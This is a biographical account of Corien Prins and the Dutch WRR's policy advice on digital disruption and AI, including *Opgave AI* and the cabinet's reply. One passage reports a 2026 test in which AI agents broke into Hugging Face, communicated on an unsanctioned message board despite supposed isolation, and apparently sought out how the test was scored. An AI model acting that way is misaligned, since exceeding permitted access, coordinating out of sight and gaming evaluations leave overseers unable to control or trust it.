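Five months after becoming chair, Prins was the main speaker when two academies for government lawyers opened their academic year on 7 September 2017, according to Academie voor Wetgeving's *Academie Actueel* (2017). She spoke about rules built into technology. A driver can break an ordinary ban on drunk driving, and a judge can consider the circumstances afterwards, but a lock that stops the car from starting rules out both. What the law means in practice then depends partly on whoever wrote the software, which the lawyers who drafted the statute may never see.

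### When systems fail

In 2019 the WRR published a report on the failure of digital systems. The English edition, *Preparing for Digital Disruption*, is by Erik Schrijvers, Prins and Reijer Passchier. Dutch policy had concentrated on preventing attacks and faults. The council thought prevention would never stop them all, and wanted the government to prepare for them as it prepares for fires and floods. One of its concerns was whether the authorities had clear legal powers to step in when a private company's failing system endangered others.

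Who pays for the damage from cyberattacks is also unsettled. In her 2022 interview for Tilburg University, Prins recalled that in 2017 hackers had spread ransomware through Ukrainian accounting software, which cost companies around the world billions. Courts later ruled that this was not an act of war, so insurers had to pay. She wondered whether they would rule the same way now that Russia had invaded Ukraine. If they did not, companies would lose their insurance cover when such attacks were most likely.

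### What AI can do for a judge

Prins and Jurgen van der Roest wrote "AI en de Rechtspraak" (2018), an article in the *Nederlands Juristenblad* whose subtitle means "More than just the 'robot judge'". That October, she listed some of the less dramatic uses of AI in a lecture at Leiden, *Digitaal recht gesproken. Recht gedaan?* (2018). She started from an old study by Hans Franken, after whom the lecture is named. He had found that prosecution offices in different districts treated drunk drivers differently, and he wanted computers to process the evidence to make their treatment more equal.

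A court could use AI to see how long its cases take, or to estimate how many more a new statute will bring. It could look for patterns in how public bodies decide on permits. It could study its own judges' work, such as whether their sentences differ in similar cases and what kind of reasoning leads to appeals. Prins noted that such analysis could also clear judges of suspicion by showing that cases that looked alike were different.

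Judges themselves had suggested pilots for judgments against defendants who do not appear, traffic fines, social security fines and minor environmental permits, among other areas. They also suggested one for the supervision of administrators who manage other people's money, where there were backlogs across the country and doubts about whether the courts checked carefully enough.

Prins wanted courts to test each use against a "compass" of values, such as independence, impartiality, privacy and the right to a fair trial. These values can conflict. A system that shows judges the usual sentence may make punishment more equal, but it may also push them towards that sentence when a case deserves a different one.

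She gave her own opinion more directly in a review for the same journal, *Juristen & digitalisering* (2020). Anna Berlee had argued in a paper for the Dutch lawyers' association that computers would take over practical tasks and leave the difficult work to lawyers, much as an autopilot assists a pilot. Older legal software had struggled with open standards such as reasonableness and fairness, which are hard to turn into fixed rules. A notary must make sure that a father who transfers his house to his daughter is not acting under pressure, and Berlee did not see how a computer could check this. In response to her paper, Eric Tjong Tjin Tai wrote that an algorithm would have to feel pain before it could administer justice.

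Prins agreed that digital systems would not soon replace lawyers, but she thought it risky for lawyers to take comfort from this. She called that attitude "techno-bagatellisering" (playing down technology). Every small use changes legal practice a little, and by the time lawyers notice the total effect, it is almost impossible to reverse. For instance, police software that predicts where crimes will happen moves law enforcement from punishment towards prevention. She wanted judges to write their own professional standards for digital tools, because leaving this to commercial suppliers could endanger judges' independence.

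Her position has held up better than the reassurances she was reviewing. Programmers had to write out the rules for older software, but a language model learns from text and can produce an argument about reasonableness without such rules. Whether it should decide the case is a separate question, and her argument for standards does not depend on limits to what machines can do.

### A technology like electricity

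On 11 June 2018, the Dutch cabinet asked the WRR for advice on AI and public values (Blok, 2021, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The council delivered it on 5 November 2021 in *Opgave AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021). Prins was the council member responsible, and the project team spoke to more than 170 outside experts. She and the two coordinators, Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers, published an English book version, *Mission AI* (Springer, 2023).

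The council answered that nobody could list in advance which values AI would affect, because AI is a system technology, meaning one that turns up everywhere, keeps improving and makes other innovations possible. It compared AI to the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. After cars arrived, legislators eventually had to weigh a whole road network against the protection of nature, an issue that would not have come up in writing safety rules for the vehicle itself.

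The comparison with electricity gives a government good reason to expect surprises, but it leaves out part of the council's own definition of AI. The council adopted the wording of a European expert group, which describes systems that, unlike electricity, analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to reach specific goals.

From the history of earlier system technologies the council derived five tasks for government and society, and it attached two recommendations to each.

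The first, demystification, means replacing exaggerated images of AI with an understanding of it. The government could start by publishing registers of the algorithms it uses. The council added that a register is only useful if it leads to a conversation with the people affected, so the government should evaluate it periodically.

Contextualization means making AI work outside the laboratory, where it needs good data, networks and trained staff. Since the government cannot help every sector, the council advised it to choose a Dutch "AI identity", a set of fields in which the country wants to develop and use AI.

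Large companies and governments are usually the first to use a new system technology, which at first strengthens their existing power. Engagement means involving other people too. The council wanted the government to help organisations for workers, patients, teachers and people in poverty build their knowledge of AI, partly through subsidies.

The council thought lawmakers were reacting to separate problems, such as biased fraud detection. It recommended legislation on surveillance, the public sector's dependence on companies and the concentration of power, before a few firms became so strong that the situation could hardly be reversed. This went further than *iOverheid*.

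Positioning concerns the country's place in the world. The council wanted less talk of a race between nations and more "AI diplomacy", especially within the European Union and in the bodies that set technical standards.

### Machines that outstrip people

The council considered it an exaggeration that AI could equal and surpass all human abilities, or even turn against humanity. It warned that excessive fear would make people reject the technology and miss its benefits, and advised the government to be critical of people who described dangerous scenarios and of those who promised too much. In the introduction, Prins and her co-authors quoted a newspaper article by the language model GPT-3, pointed out that people had done much of the work on it, and predicted that humans would go on writing journalism and reports like theirs.

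This part of the report has aged worst. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled VP versus VNP, a problem about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

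The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which is far from turning against humanity, and AI does not yet surpass people at everything. But an official who had learned to treat such scenarios as myths would have been badly prepared for that summer. The dismissal also fits poorly with the council's main argument that nobody can foresee the effects of a system technology, which leaves little basis for ruling out the most serious ones. A year earlier, Prins had warned lawyers against much the same kind of reassurance.

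### The cabinet's reply

Blok, the minister who sent the report to parliament, left the reply to the next cabinet. Its reply came on 7 October 2022 with a covering letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022). The cabinet agreed to set up an algorithm register and eventually to make it a legal requirement for public bodies. It also promised €2 million a year until 2026 for people's digital skills.

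It declined to choose fields for a Dutch AI identity, and preferred to invest in knowledge that several sectors could use, because AI has such broad effects. It was using the council's own description of AI to argue against the council's recommendation, but it did not answer the council's worry that some important sectors would fail to make the necessary changes by themselves.

The cabinet also saw no use in making broad choices in advance about how to regulate AI. It considered existing law a solid basis and expected European legislation, including the AI Act, to add to it. It fully accepted that the digital market needed a different balance of power, but said the EU could achieve this most effectively. That is a fair point about the conduct of American companies, but less convincing about the public sector's dependence on them, since Dutch public bodies decide for themselves what to buy.

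The council's final recommendation was an AI coordination centre under a committee of ministers, so that politicians could decide quickly when necessary. The cabinet pointed instead to a new committee of senior civil servants from nearly all ministries and offered regular consultation on AI. This may have improved the exchange of information, but it did not provide the direct link to ministers that the council considered essential. A parliamentary committee discussed the cabinet's reply on 25 January 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Two months later, *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023) took up the call for a coordination centre.

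Outside government, the Amsterdam institute Waag recommends the report in an undated guide, *WRR Rapport 105*, as the leading Dutch policy account of AI. The institute's director and chief technology officer had both commented on a draft of the report, so Waag's recommendation is not entirely independent.

### Advice for the next cabinet

An external committee evaluated the council's work in the period of the AI report. Subramaniam, Denktaş and colleagues (2023), in *Ruimte voor bezinning*, praised the quality of its advice and thought no other Dutch advisory body combined a long-term view with such a broad field. The council had commissioned the evaluation and selected the committee itself, and 16 of the 40 people interviewed came from inside the WRR. The committee still passed on blunt remarks. One person compared the longer reports to a telephone book. The AI report had taken almost three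 and a half years, and another person said the council could not take three years over a subject when things were moving so fast.

The committee found that the council often had limited immediate effect on government policy because coalition agreements had already settled much of it. One person said that the WRR advises for the next cabinet. This happened with *Opgave AI*, which one cabinet requested and another answered.

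The committee saw more influence in the longer term and outside the cabinet. Its examples included *Weten is nog geen doen* ("Knowing is not yet doing"), on whether citizens can manage what policies demand of them. Many graduates knew they had to cancel their free public transport card but failed to do so. Council members and staff later worked with officials on a test for new policies. Officials could apply the report's question to one policy at a time, which is much easier than reorganising how ministries deal with AI.

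Prins acknowledged this problem in a speech for the council's fiftieth anniversary, published in *WRR-Lustrumsymposium* (2022), by Prins, van Dijck and Dijsselbloem. She said that the council had often called for more coordinated and strategic government and that the message risked losing its effect. *Opgave AI* had repeated it only a few months before. She concluded that the council would have to study the government itself.

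### The Stevin Prize and the University Professorship

In October 2023 Prins received the Stevin Prize, worth €1.5 million, from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) for her contribution to law and technology and to policymaking. In Tilburg University's interview *Corien Prins* (2023), she described three plans for the money.

Each year, two recent PhD graduates would spend six months at an advisory council or in the research department of the House of Representatives. They would learn to give advice and to say where their knowledge ends and political choice begins. A training programme would teach similar skills to scientists, officials and politicians. The third plan was to research which scientific advice on regulating technology governments adopt, which they reject, and why.

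She did not want "yet another organization". This was a change from *iOverheid* and *Opgave AI*, which had both recommended new bodies that the government declined to create. The research plan is probably the most valuable of the three, because she says scientists hardly ever check whether anyone uses their advice.

She is also involved in a ten-year research project on the algorithmic society, which Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam leads. NWO granted it €21.3 million, and the cabinet mentioned the grant in its reply to the WRR as an example of work on human-centred AI. Prins has been a University Professor since March 2025, and her task is to encourage research across Tilburg's faculties and make it more visible to the public, according to Univers.

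### What independence costs

In February 2025 Prins returned to the subject of her 2017 talk before the Senate's committee on digitalisation. She pointed out that an Act usually does not regulate the software that will carry it out, so senators should ask how programmers will handle open standards and hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when it works out unfairly. They should also ask whether the code will be public and which suppliers the government will depend on. The Dutch Senate can pass or reject a bill but not amend it, so such questions will mostly produce promises from ministers.

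A month later the House's committee for digital affairs asked how to define and measure autonomy in AI. In *Factsheet Digitale strategische autonomie*, Sheikh and Prins (2025) advised against a single definition. Autonomy may mean that a country's companies can compete, that other countries depend on it, that it has public alternatives, that it can impose its own rules, or that foreigners cannot disrupt its technology. A large market share can hide a serious weakness. The Dutch company ASML, for example, leads the world in chipmaking machines but still needs American parts and Chinese raw materials.

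They thought the Netherlands had good researchers and digital networks, but that it had less usable data than the United States and too little patient investment, and depended heavily on American chips. They also repeated the council's advice to choose sectors, such as farming, logistics and care, so that these would not come to depend on dominant foreign companies for innovation. The cabinet had rejected that advice in 2022.

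Early in 2026 Prins applied the same concern to universities in an interview with Univers. The interview took place on Microsoft Teams, which she agreed was ironic. Tilburg was testing Nextcloud, a German alternative, but she considered Microsoft's product better. She asked whether universities would "settle for a little less quality to get more independence".

She objected to the way AI suppliers combine their products, but not to AI itself, since students will work in a world that uses it. A university that stores its data with a cloud company also gets that company's AI tools, and she said the company can train its models because so many customers use its cloud. She wanted universities to build their own applications, partly through SURF, their shared digital network. *iOverheid* had advised outsourcing most such work.

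Prins estimated that nine in ten lecturers and researchers used ChatGPT or Copilot, including colleagues who wanted to get rid of big tech. She asked whether those colleagues would accept a ban from the university's board, without saying whether it should impose one, and expected them to invoke their freedom to choose their own teaching tools. She hoped a vanguard would switch first and suggested, with a laugh, a "big tech independence day" at the start of the academic year.

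Volunteers alone will probably not achieve much. A lecturer who switches has to use a worse product, and the university stays as dependent as before because everyone else still meets on Teams. The board would have to decide for the whole university, or at least make the alternative the default. Prins was firmer about the government. She said it had to act against the excesses of big tech without delay, although society would need patience while alternatives developed. She expected the WRR to publish a report on strategic autonomy around the summer of 2026.

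### Her successor

On 30 October 2026 the cabinet agreed to appoint Dirk Schoenmaker as the next chair, according to Rijksoverheid. He is a professor of finance at Erasmus University Rotterdam and works on sustainable finance, central banks and European integration. He takes over on 1 February 2027 and will keep his professorship for one day a week. Prins leaves in January after almost ten years. The April 2022 end date on Tilburg University's research portal marks only the end of her first five years as chair.
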